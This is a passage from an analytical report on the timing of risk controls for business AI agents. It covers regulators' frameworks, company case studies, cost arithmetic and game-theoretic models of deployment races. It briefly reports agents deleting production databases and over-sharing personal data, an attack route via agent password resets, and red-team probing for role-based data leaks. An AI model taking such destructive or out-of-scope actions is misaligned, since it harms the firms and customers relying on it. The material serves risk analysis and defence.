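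They don't define "mature", so a firm can't tell when the restriction will end. They also recommend phased deployment with growing access and autonomy, which fits poorly with a limit to low-risk tasks. The most likely reading is that a firm may widen an agent's use within low-risk work but shouldn't use it for anything riskier.

Singapore's government takes a staged position. MDDI launched its framework for agents at Davos on 22 January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework has four dimensions:

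- The organisation assesses the risks and sets limits on the agent before building it.
- It makes particular people accountable for what the agent does.
- It puts technical controls in place during development, testing and use.
- It gives the agent's users the information and training to use it responsibly.

Because organisations can't foresee every risk, IMDA expects them to repeat these steps. If monitoring turns up something odd, the organisation reassesses the limits.

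One of IMDA's case studies shows how this works. Dayos, a company that sells automation software, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
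|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a fix and carry it out once the user confirms; a reviewer later audits a sample |
| 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Find the likely cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

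Dayos retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It says it will reconsider the bottom row as safeguards improve and real use shows that they work.

The top row shows how easy it is to misjudge reversibility. Dayos automates password resets because staff can reverse them. But an attacker who gets the agent to reset a colleague's password could copy that colleague's files within minutes, and a second reset wouldn't undo the copying. Asking the user to confirm wouldn't help, because the attacker would be the one confirming, so Dayos would need a separate check of who is making the request.

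The drug company MSD takes a similar approach. It sorts its agents into five levels of agency, and before allowing the higher levels it wants to finish building software that enforces its policies while agents run. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them against clear performance standards. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that by September 2026 fear of rogue agents was leading firms to limit autonomy.

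The third position is to deploy now and build the controls alongside. The consulting firm Bain argues carefully for something close to this. Its consultants warn that moving too slowly can be a strategic risk, and that legal and risk staff tend to say no when they first hear of a project at final sign-off. They recommend including a risk specialist in the project team from the start. One bank that did so had fewer handoffs and delivered faster. Bain tells firms not to wait for better technology, but it also suggests low-risk pilots, so in practice its advice overlaps with Singapore's.

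Prosus, the technology group that owns Just Eat Takeaway.com and iFood, has gone further. Its 40,000 employees built more than 60,000 agents in about eighteen months, according to Prosus' *The Coming Age of AI Colleagues*. Employees may freely make up to 200 AI requests an hour. Above that, they need their department's approval, which Prosus says is because of cost.

Fortune (2023) quotes the investor Reid Hoffman saying that people should pay attention to the risks, but "the real important thing is to not fumble the future". This is a blunt statement of the general attitude, but he was talking about AI as a whole, before most companies had agents, and he had money in the industry.

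Suppose the purchasing agent has matched invoices without a mistake for six months, and the manufacturer wants it to start drafting payments. On the strict view, the manufacturer should wait, because the agent's record doesn't make the field's standards more mature. On the staged view, the record justifies giving the agent more work, provided that the limits for the next stage are ready. A firm that builds controls alongside deployment would have let the agent draft payments in the first week and added a spending cap after seeing what went wrong.

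### The argument in full

The case for controls first needs five premises:

1. Agents can cause losses that are fast or irreversible.
2. Risk controls reduce those losses substantially.
3. Controls are harder to add later, because the firm's work comes to depend on the agent.
4. A firm knows enough before deployment to design the controls.
5. The delay costs less than the losses it avoids.

**Therefore** the controls should work before wide deployment begins.

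The argument depends on all of these premises. For example, if controls were just as easy to add later, a firm could often accept a few months of extra risk to get the agent's benefits sooner.

### Agents can cause fast or irreversible loss

The coding agent at PocketOS deleted a production database in nine seconds, before anyone could have stepped in. IMDA says that agents in general can act too quickly for oversight to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. It adds that one mistake, such as a false stock figure, can grow as later steps build on it.

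A sceptic can fairly answer that most agents have far less power than that. The most common jobs for agents at Prosus are reviewing large sets of data (9.6% of agents), sorting messages and reviews (7.8%) and writing marketing material (4.3%). A bad first draft of an advertisement wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. There have also been fewer disasters than the headlines suggest. PocketOS apparently got all its data back, and TV4 concluded that no agent was involved in the loss of its television series.

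But the premise only has to hold for agents that can pay, delete, publish or commit the firm to something, and these include some of the most valuable agents. One Prosus company uses agents to run a marketplace for outside sellers. The agents bring sellers on board, make decisions and pass unusual cases to an employee, and the company expects the marketplace to add $83 million a year in revenue. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* also says that the autonomy that makes agents useful leaves more room for them to misread what a user wants and act on the mistake.

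So the premise is sound for agents whose actions can have lasting effects. It gives a company little reason to delay deploying a drafting assistant, unless the assistant can also read confidential files and send messages.

### Controls reduce the loss substantially

How true this is depends heavily on the control. If the manufacturer's finance system refuses every request from the agent to change a bank account number, that route to fraud is closed. Human approval is much weaker, judging by how few dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused. A firm that relied on approvals alone would delay deployment for a weak control.

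Evidence about whole organisations is poor. Deloitte reports that companies succeeding with agents start with lower-risk uses, build up governance and expand deliberately. That pattern fits the premise, but it would also appear if well-run companies were better at both governance and agents. A convincing study would compare losses at similar firms with and without particular controls.

The more damaging objection is that many controls exist only on paper. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders, only 21% said their organisation had mature governance for agents, such as clear limits on what agents may decide, live monitoring and full audit trails. TechRadar's *A live operational risk*, an article by an executive at the security company Exabeam, describes organisations that write principles and set up review boards but rarely build anything to enforce them while an agent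 is running. Exabeam has an obvious interest in saying so, but a Bain article on agents agrees, noting that a policy document applies "only when someone remembers to check it".

The manufacturer could spend three months on this kind of work, adopting an AI policy, holding four review board meetings and signing off a risk register, and the agent could still edit suppliers' bank details at the end. The firm would have delayed deployment by three months and become almost no safer.

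The remedy is to test whether the control works instead of asking whether it exists. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel did this for an agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company. The agent answers employees' questions from internal data, and each employee should see only what their role allows. Knovel's testers logged in to accounts with restricted access and approached forbidden subjects indirectly. For example, they used an account limited to property data to ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue. To find leaks, they compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

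The premise therefore holds for controls that somebody has tried to break. Anyone arguing for waiting should name each of those controls, because a general "governance" effort can take a year and leave the agent's access unchanged.

### Controls are harder to add once work depends on the agent

David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The second half of the dilemma is the case for acting early.

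The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a procurement agent with too much access. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions without checking them. To remove some of its access, the organisation then has to find out what else will break.

People come to depend on agents too. Prosus found that once an agent worked, employees were reluctant to change the model behind it, even when a cheaper one would have done the job. Employees who resist a change that saves money will probably also resist an added approval step. Prosus estimates an agent's worth by asking managers what would happen to revenue or costs if somebody permanently deleted it tonight, and their answers also indicate how much they depend on it. A manager who expects serious losses won't want to switch the agent off for a fortnight while engineers narrow its permissions.

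If employees have also lost the skill of doing the work by hand, a risk IMDA raises too, the firm can't pause the agent without stopping the work.

Business writers often say that adding controls later costs more, without measuring how much more. Deloitte calls adding oversight later "likely a slower, costlier route", and Bain thinks fixes are less expensive early on. Both claims are plausible, but both firms sell advice on such projects, and neither gives a figure for agents.

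Recent incidents provide some evidence on the other side. Railway delayed deletions through its API, and Replit separated its databases, only after agents had deleted customers' data. Both companies already had many customers by then. Bain reports that the big agent platforms are starting to include agent identities, registers and monitoring as standard features, so a firm may soon be able to switch on controls it would once have had to build.

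But those were changes that few legitimate jobs would notice. Hardly anyone needs to delete a storage volume within the next minute. The difficulty depends on what the control takes away, as the purchasing agent shows after a year of use:

| Control | Difficulty of adding it after a year | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Daily spending cap | Low | It affects only unusual days |
| Alert on unusual activity | Low, perhaps easier than at the start | The firm now knows what normal activity looks like |
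| Off switch | Moderate | Staff can build it quickly, but using it stops work that nobody else does |
| Narrower permissions | High | Nobody knows which jobs rely on the broad ones |
| Separate identities for agents that share a login | High | Staff must trace every connection that uses the login |
| Logs of earlier changes | Impossible for the past year | Nobody recorded the old values |

The ratings are judgements, but they suggest that the premise is true of permissions, identities and logs, and mostly false of caps and alerts. A firm in a hurry could wait until the second month to add alerts, but it would regret waiting that long to add logs.

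### A firm knows enough beforehand to design controls

The first half of Collingridge's dilemma counts against acting early. If nobody knows how agents will fail, a firm may spend three months building the wrong controls.

The agencies supply evidence for both sides. They regard agents as IT systems, to which organisations can apply proven principles such as least privilege, layered defences and incident response. Most of the prerequisites in their appendix would be familiar to a security engineer with no knowledge of AI agents. But they also write that unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to assess the risks fully before deployment, and that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably.

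Advocates of early deployment say that organisations learn through use. A practitioner quoted by Shimabukuro (2026) recalls starting with people at every other step of an agent's work and learning from experience which of those steps needed a person, after the team had been unable to work this out by planning.

GovTech learned similar things from its coding agents. According to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, it built central logging and monitoring during the first phase and tested its guardrails with simulated attacks. It also found that constant requests for approval were wearing employees out, so it let agents run some commands without approval in an isolated part of the computer. Its first scheme for connecting agents to outside tools needed a complicated set-up on each developer's machine, which GovTech simplified.

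What firms learn can also go out of date. Resilient Cyber reports that in Anthropic's usage study of Claude Code, the longest 0.1% of the agent's uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. A firm that had planned its supervision around the shorter runs would have had to revise its plan by the next quarter.

All this is good evidence that a firm can't design every control beforehand, but weaker evidence for deploying without controls. GovTech learned its lessons under the tight limits of its first phase. The practitioner's team began with more supervision than it needed and then removed some. In both cases the early controls were partly wrong, but they were too strict rather than too loose.

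That direction matters because firms notice permissions that are too narrow sooner than permissions that are too broad. If a permission is too narrow, the agent stops halfway through a job and somebody complains the same morning. If it is too broad, the agent works normally until a loss occurs. A firm that starts tight therefore learns quickly where to loosen, while a firm that starts loose may go a year before a loss shows it where to tighten.

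Some of the learning can also happen before live use, because tests can reveal the kind of surprise that people expect only after deployment. In Google's trial of browser agents with Singapore government agencies, one task was to help people apply for social assistance. The agent often included personal details that the application didn't need. When the testers read its recorded reasoning, they found it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it was given.

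A firm can also limit a failure without predicting how it will happen, for example by blocking changes to bank details. Collingridge himself thought that people should favour choices they can correct later, and that forecasting was the wrong goal. The agencies, which prefer reversibility, give much the same advice.

A firm usually knows enough to limit an agent's access, spending and reach, but often not enough to place approval steps or set alert levels well, and it should expect to get those wrong at first.

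### The delay costs less than the loss it avoids

Suppose a large distributor expects an agent to save it $200,000 a month. Building the controls first would take three months, so waiting costs $600,000. Without controls, the firm puts the chance of a $5 million loss in the first year at 20%. Waiting pays if:

monthly benefit × months of delay < size of the loss × fall in its probability

The answer depends on how well the controls work:

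| Chance of the loss with controls | Expected loss avoided | Cost of the delay | Net result of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $750,000 | $600,000 | Gain of $150,000 |
| 8% | $600,000 | $600,000 | Break-even |
| 10% | $500,000 | $600,000 | Loss of $100,000 |

The controls have to cut the chance by at least 12 percentage points. Nobody at the distributor can tell beforehand whether they will cut it to 5% or to 10%, so a calculation like this can't settle the decision on its own and is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. A board might also reject the calculation if a $5 million loss would bankrupt the firm.

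#### Whether the benefit is real

The $200,000 a month is a forecast, and forecasts of this kind are often too high. McKinsey's *One year of agentic AI* reports that more companies are struggling to see value from agents than are having early success, and that some have rehired people where agents failed. If the true saving were $100,000 a month, waiting would cost $300,000 and would be worthwhile in every row of the table.

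Most individual agents save far less than that. At Prosus, 82% of the agents whose benefit is measured in hours save under 20 hours a month. Assuming an hour is worth $50, delaying one of these agents by three months costs less than $3,000. At Dayos, three months of the old licence fees came to about $30,000.

Delay is harder to justify for the few agents that matter a lot. Prosus estimates that about 2% of its active agents produce a hugely disproportionate share of the benefit. Delaying the $83 million marketplace by three months would have put off about $21 million in revenue, though revenue isn't profit and the figure is a projection. Prosus also probably found its best agents by letting thousands of employees try things, which an advocate of early deployment would cite. But a firm starting today has less need to search, because Prosus's companies kept arriving independently at the same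 20 uses, and Prosus has now published examples of them.

#### Unapproved agents

The calculation also assumes that the firm runs no risk while it waits, but employees who want an agent may install one themselves. OpenClaw, for example, is a free agent that works through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack, and its developers released it with limited security controls. IMDA advises against installing it on a main work computer that holds sensitive data. A purchasing clerk with 60 unread invoices might install it anyway and connect it to the company mailbox. The agent would then have all of the clerk's access, with no one at the firm responsible for it and no log of what it does.

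If such use carried even a 3% chance of the $5 million loss during the three months, the expected cost would be $150,000, which cancels the whole gain from waiting in the best row of the table. People want these tools; at Prosus, employees' personal assistants are the third largest group of agents, at 14%.

This is a strong argument against making employees wait for any agent at all. None of the three positions requires that, since even the Five Eyes agencies allow agents for low-risk tasks. If the distributor gives its staff an approved assistant with limited access in the first week, fewer of them will look for another. Some will still look if the approved assistant can't do what they want.

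#### Comparing the delay with the real alternative

A bigger problem with the table is that it compares waiting for controls with never having any, which hardly anyone recommends. The serious alternative to waiting is to deploy today and have the same controls working in three months.

The two plans then differ only in the first three months. By deploying at once, the distributor gains $600,000. If the 20% risk is spread evenly over the year, a quarter of it falls in those months, so the expected loss is:

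¼ × 20% × $5 million = $250,000

Deploying first comes out ahead by $350,000, even with controls good enough to make waiting pay in the earlier table.

That result assumes that the controls arrive on time and cost no more to add to a running system than to build in from the start. Each month of delay loses the firm about $62,500 of their benefit (15% of $5 million, divided by 12). A delay of about five and a half months would erase the advantage, as would $350,000 in extra engineering or some mixture of the two. The fifth premise therefore depends on the third, and the strength of the whole argument depends on how much harder it is to add controls later, which nobody seems to have measured.

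#### Waiting only for the dangerous part

The distributor can do better than either plan by splitting the agent's work. Suppose that low-risk tasks bring 60% of the benefit and only a tenth of the risk:

| | Low-risk tasks | High-risk tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit over three months | $360,000 | $240,000 |
| Chance of the $5 million loss in a year without controls | 2% | 18% |
| Expected loss over three months without controls | $25,000 | $225,000 |
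| Net gain from starting at once | $335,000 | $15,000 |

Holding back the low-risk tasks would waste money. For the high-risk tasks, starting at once gains only $15,000. If the controls would cut that risk by three quarters, a delay of just over a week would cancel the gain. Software projects often run late, so the firm should wait for the controls before starting those tasks.

These shares are invented, and a firm whose benefits came mostly from the risky tasks would get a different answer. But the split is much like the one Dayos made when it automated 60% of its tickets and kept its agent away from the most dangerous 10%.

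The firm can also shorten the wait by choosing which controls to build first. A spending cap that held the worst loss to $1 million would cut the year's expected loss from $1 million to $200,000, even if the chance of a loss stayed at 20%. That saves $800,000, more than the three-month programme saves in the best row of the first table. If the cap took a week to set up, the delay would cost about $46,000. Caps work only on losses that the firm can count as they happen, such as payments, so the distributor would still need other controls before letting the agent near confidential contracts.

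Controls can raise the benefit as well as lower the risk. PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* makes the stronger claim that productivity depends more on oversight than on how good the model is. The bank that put risk specialists in its project teams is a small piece of evidence for this, because it delivered faster with them than without them. If such teams can build the controls while others are still connecting the agent to the firm's systems, some of the three months adds no delay.

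All of these sums use a fixed cost of $200,000 for each month the distributor waits. That cost rises if a rival deploys first and takes some of the distributor's customers.

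## Why competition can push firms to deploy before they are ready

By starting its agent's high-risk tasks before the controls were ready, the distributor gained only $15,000 over three months. Now suppose a rival announces that its own agent will handle the same tasks from next week, and the distributor expects to lose $50,000 of profit to it in every month that it holds back. The gain from starting at once rises to:

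$15,000 + 3 × $50,000 = $165,000

Although only the rival's plans have changed and the agent is as dangerous as before, the controls would now have to be almost three months late to cancel the gain, instead of just over a week.

### What counts as a race

In a race to deploy, each organisation deploys sooner than it otherwise would because it expects to lose by being later than its rivals. A manager can check for a race by asking when the firm would deploy if every rival had reliably promised to wait. If the date stays the same, the firm isn't racing. The distributor's low-risk tasks are profitable with or without a rival, so starting them this week is ordinary early adoption.

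Firms also copy each other for reasons that have little to do with losing customers. *Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) distinguishes firms that follow others who seem better informed from firms that imitate rivals to keep level with them. Only the second motive produces a race. A distributor that buys an agent because a well-run hospital group has one is following a fashion, since the hospital group can't take its customers. News that such agents often go wrong may end a fashion, but a firm in a race can know the risks and still deploy early.

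The race among AI laboratories to develop stronger models is separate from the race among organisations to deploy agents. It can add to the pressure on those organisations, because each new model gives their rivals something new to deploy. But two distributors could race to deploy the same agent even if no laboratory ever released another model.

### A game between two firms

Suppose the distributor and its rival each decide whether to deploy now or wait for controls, without knowing what the other will do. If both wait, each gains $6 million. If only one deploys early, it wins customers from the other and gains $10 million, while the firm that waited gains $2 million. If both deploy early, neither wins customers from the other, so each gains $6 million. Deploying early also costs a firm *L*, its expected losses from running the agent without controls.

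The distributor's profit, in millions of dollars, is then:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor waits | 6 | 2 |
| Distributor deploys early | 10 − L | 6 − L |

The rival faces the same table with the roles reversed.

Let *L* be 3. If the rival waits, the distributor earns 7 by deploying early and 6 by waiting. If the rival deploys early, the distributor earns 3 by deploying early and 2 by waiting. Deploying early is better by 1 in both cases, and the rival's managers can make the same calculation. So both firms deploy early and earn 3 each, half of what each would have earned if both had waited.

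Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has counted the full $3 million of its expected losses, so neither has misjudged or ignored the risk.

Deploying early raises a firm's gross gain by 4 whatever the rival does, from 6 to 10 if the rival waits and from 2 to 6 if it also deploys early. Waiting is therefore better in both cases when *L* is above 4. If *L* is 5, for example, a firm that deploys early earns 5 instead of 6 against a rival that waits, and 1 instead of 2 against a rival that deploys early.

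A modest improvement in safety can therefore leave both firms worse off. If better models cut *L* from 5 to 3, both firms switch from waiting to deploying early, and each firm's profit falls from 6 to 3. Further improvements raise profit again, but it returns to 6 only when *L* reaches zero.

### When a promise is enough

Now suppose that a lone early deployer gains only 8, perhaps because some customers are reluctant to switch to a firm with an untried agent, and that *L* is still 3. If the rival waits, the distributor earns 5 by deploying early and 6 by waiting, so it waits. If the rival deploys early, the distributor earns 3 by deploying early and 2 by waiting, so it still deploys early.

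Each firm now does what it expects the other to do, which makes this a coordination game. Both can settle on waiting, or both can settle on deploying early. If *p* is the chance that the rival waits, the distributor's expected profits are:

waiting: 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p

deploying early: 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p

Waiting is better when *p* is above one half. Even a false rumour that the rival is about to deploy could push the distributor's estimate of *p* below that.

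The two games need different remedies. Suppose the two chief executives promise each other to wait. In the coordination game, a firm that believes the other's promise does best by keeping its own. The firms mainly need a way to reassure each other, such as a common start date set by a trade body or an outside auditor who confirms that neither has deployed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that believes the other's promise can earn $7 million instead of $6 million by breaking its own. Reassurance doesn't help there, so the profits have to change. An enforceable penalty of more than $1 million for deploying without controls, in a contract or in law, would be enough.

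Repeated dealings can also sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish the other next time. Repetition may help less here, since a firm can be first to deploy a given kind of agent only once. But each new stage of autonomy might count as another round.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) draw the same distinction in *The AI Layoff Trap*, using a model of firms that replace workers with AI. They conclude that no voluntary agreement among the firms would hold, because each firm gains by automating further whatever the others do. They contrast this with a coordination failure, which communication could resolve.

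People in a laboratory race seem to respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a participant 1.5 steps forward instead of one and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that participant's own risk of a setback at the end. The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference.

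Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. They also tended to choose it more often when they were behind, although this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. If the patterns hold for managers too, a firm's visible choice to wait or hurry may encourage its rivals to do the same.

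### Pre-emption

The two-firm game allows only two dates, now and later. In practice, a firm can choose any date and bring it forward when it learns of a rival's plans. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) shows what can result.

*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of this research, sets out the assumptions. Two identical firms can each adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. The first to adopt takes profit from the other until the other follows. Each firm immediately sees what its rival has done, and neither can commit to an adoption date in advance. For an AI agent, the falling cost could include expected losses, which shrink as the firm finishes its controls.

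Here is an invented example, in millions of dollars:

| Date of first deployment | Profit of the firm that goes first | Profit of the firm that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Month 9 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Month 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Month 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Today | 1 | 4 |

Each firm would most like to go first in month 12. But if the distributor plans to deploy then, its rival can earn nearly as much by deploying in month 11, and far more than it would earn by following. The distributor then does better by moving to month 10, and so on. This stops at month 3, when going first earns no more than following. One firm deploys then, the other follows later, and each earns 4.5, so the race has eliminated the advantage of going first.

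The result depends on the firms being unable to commit to adoption dates in advance. Hoppe explains that in an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, firms fix their dates at the outset, and the first adopter keeps its advantage. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms may adopt late together, much as both can wait in the coordination game. Their finding that the two firms end up with equal profits doesn't generally extend to markets with more than two firms.

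This model includes no harm to anyone outside the two firms, so early adoption need not be bad for the public. Customers might well prefer month 3 to month 12, since a race to deploy a harmless agent could bring its benefits sooner. Gans (2024) points out that economists of innovation have usually worried about new technology spreading too slowly, whereas calls to pause AI reflect the opposite worry.

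Fear of being left behind can even lead a firm to deploy at an expected loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a "suicide region" where this happens in a model of developers racing towards artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most intellectual work. It can also happen in the two-firm game. Suppose the firm left behind loses 2 instead of gaining 2, and *L* is 7. If the distributor expects its rival to deploy early, it can deploy too and lose 1, or wait and lose 2. It deploys, although each firm would have earned 6 if both had waited.

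### More rivals and fiercer rivalry

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has several teams of developers competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

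If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, each one chooses:

safety = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Here *n* is the number of teams and μ is how widely their skill can vary. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it regards another team's success as no better than a disaster. With μ at 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
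|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 50% |
| Five teams | 60% | 80% |

The race can become more dangerous when teams know how skilled they are. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team learns only its own skill or both teams' skill.

Distributors differ from these teams because several of them can profit from agents at once, and one firm's failure doesn't end the business of all the others. The effect of enmity probably applies best to distributors, since enmity resembles the amount a firm loses when its rival gets ahead, which was 4 in the two-firm game. A firm with long customer contracts would lose less than that and could wait longer to deploy.

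The finding about information is less relevant to the coordination game, because it concerns what developers know about each other's skill, while distributors need to know each other's plans. Two distributors are safer when each can see that the other is waiting.

### Losses that fall on others

So far each firm has borne the losses from its own failures. But if the distributor's agent leaks its customers' prices or sends hospitals the wrong goods, much of the damage falls on the customers.

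Suppose deploying early causes expected damage of 5, of which the firm bears 3 and its customers bear 2. If the firm bore all 5, it would wait, because the damage would exceed the extra 4 it gains by deploying early. Since it bears only 3, it deploys early, and so does its rival. Each firm earns 3 and the customers lose 4 in total, for a combined benefit of 2. If both firms had waited, it would have been 12. Both would wait if the law or a contract made each firm also bear just over half of the damage that now falls on its customers.

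*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies this problem across a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, but people become more confident that it is safe the longer none occurs. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The damage is larger the more powerful the technology has become, and firms bear only part of it.

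In this model, a sector should switch once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from a disaster. Firms apply the same rule but count only their own share of the damage, so they switch too soon. The economists illustrate the model with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, an average of 20 years before a disaster would appear, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. For a sector in which the damage would be four times its output, their formula with the lower of their two growth rates implies that the sector should switch after about 40 years, but that its firms will switch after about 29 years if they bear half of the damage.

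Those dates follow from assumptions about very large disasters and don't show when a distributor should deploy an agent. But the reason for the gap applies more widely. Each sector in the model has a single representative firm with no rivals, so private adoption can be too fast even without competition, which would give firms another reason to hurry.

Sectors may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Such a company has little reason to wait, even though the public has good reason to want it to. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. They acknowledge that if early use taught people how to use it safely, it could be worth trying it in a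 few sectors first.

Some losses fall on rivals instead of customers. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, laid-off workers spend less, so every firm in the market loses sales. In their illustrative example, automating a job that pays $100 saves a firm $70 and costs the market $35 in lost sales. If ten firms share the market, the firm that automates bears only $3.50 of that loss. In a market with very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for all the firms together.

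An agent failure could have a similar effect if it made customers distrust every distributor that uses agents. Even a firm that carefully counted its own lost sales would leave out its rivals' losses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the same conclusion about two developers who face a common disaster, because each counts only its own ruin.

### When rivals don't cause a race

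A firm that waits may learn from the mistakes of one that deploys first. In one of Hoppe's own models, nobody knows whether a technology will be profitable until one firm adopts it and everyone sees the result. If success is likely, both firms race to be first. If it is less likely, each firm prefers to let the other try first, and the second to adopt earns more. Near the point between these two cases, a slightly lower chance of success raises both firms' profits because it ends the race. This is the reverse of the two-firm game, in which making agents slightly safer started a race.

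Firms that deploy agents late can already benefit from other firms' failures. Railway's customers, for example, now have a delay on deletions that PocketOS lacked. But firms can't learn from a failure that a rival keeps quiet. And if every firm waits for another to go first, a useful agent may arrive late or never.

Customers may reward reliability, so a later firm with a better product could win them back. Hoppe describes a model, developed with Ulrich Lehmann-Grube, in which the first firm enjoys a temporary monopoly and the second enters with higher quality. The firms race to be first if quality improves cheaply with time, but the second firm earns more if each improvement takes expensive research. Either way, customers have to be able to tell which product is better. A buyer can see that one distributor's agent replies faster, but may not find out for a year that it also leaks prices.

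Controls can also speed up deployment. The bank that put risk specialists in its project teams delivered sooner than before, and a firm in that position does not have to give up speed to build controls first. Acemoglu and Lensman note that if regulation or something else can prevent misuse, faster adoption may become the best policy.

Even where controls do take time, a firm that starts its low-risk tasks at once loses fewer customers to a rival that deploys everything. The table shows how such changes affect the two-firm game when *L* is 3:

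| Change | Profit if the rival waits | Profit if the rival deploys early | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wait 6, deploy 7 | Wait 2, deploy 3 | Both deploy early |
| Cautious customers cut the lone deployer's gain to 8 | Wait 6, deploy 5 | Wait 2, deploy 3 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| The later firm learns from the early one's mistakes and gains 5 | Wait 6, deploy 7 | Wait 5, deploy 3 | One deploys early and the other waits |
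| Both start low-risk tasks at once, so a lone early deployer gains 8 and the later firm gains 4 | Wait 6, deploy 5 | Wait 4, deploy 3 | Both wait with the risky tasks |

The last row is the most useful to a manager because a firm can create part of that situation on its own. The distributor can start using agents for its low-risk tasks, which limits both what a rival can take from it and what it loses by waiting.

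### Evidence on going first

All these models depend on how much a firm gains by being first. Research on new products long suggested that the gain was large. In a large business database, firms that called themselves pioneers had an average market share of 29%. But the database left out firms that had failed, and 52% of the firms in it called themselves pioneers, sometimes several in the same market.

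Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tried to avoid both problems by working from books and articles, many written while the markets were forming. They examined 50 kinds of product and compared pioneers with early leaders in 36 of them. A pioneer was the first firm to sell the product, and an early leader was the firm with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
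|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. For example, Chux sold disposable nappies from 1950, but Pampers arrived in 1961 and became the market leader.

The pioneers' results are good evidence that the advantage of going first often doesn't last. The comparison with early leaders is weaker evidence, because Golder and Tellis chose those firms for having already got ahead. They also measured market share instead of profit, so some pioneers may have made good money before they disappeared. The pioneers' average market share of 10% counts failed firms as zero, while those that survived averaged 19%.

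Later work mostly supports the idea that a good product can make up for a late start. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) describes how Nestlé's Taster's Choice overtook Maxwell House's Maxim, the pioneer in freeze-dried coffee. Hoppe reports that the paper's own analysis, of 13 brands of prescription drugs, found that innovative latecomers could overtake pioneers. But she also cites a study of 112 French industrial products in which followers did better the sooner they entered, so delay can still hurt a firm that doesn't need to be first.

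These studies are about companies that sold a new product. A distributor that uses an agent to process orders is more like a factory that buys a new machine, and the evidence that such buyers race is mixed. Hoppe reports David Genesove's study of American newspapers in the 1960s, when a new kind of printing press became available. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy the press, which suggests that rivalry had encouraged papers to adopt it. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that the timing of firms' adoption depended on how many others had adopted or on the order of adoption. Expected prices and firm size mattered more.

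None of this research measures what a distributor loses by deploying an agent three months after its rival. Some latecomers in Golder and Tellis's study won despite being years behind, so a delay of a few months seems unlikely to decide the future of most firms. It could matter more where customers sign long contracts and the first firm to offer a service signs up most of them.

A race can start even if the advantage of deploying first is small, as long as managers believe it is large. Suppose a lone early deployer would gain 8, but both firms think it would gain 10. Both deploy early and earn 3 each. Because both deployed, neither learns what it would have gained by deploying alone, and their managers can go on believing that they had no choice.

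## How strong the pressure is and what it does to controls

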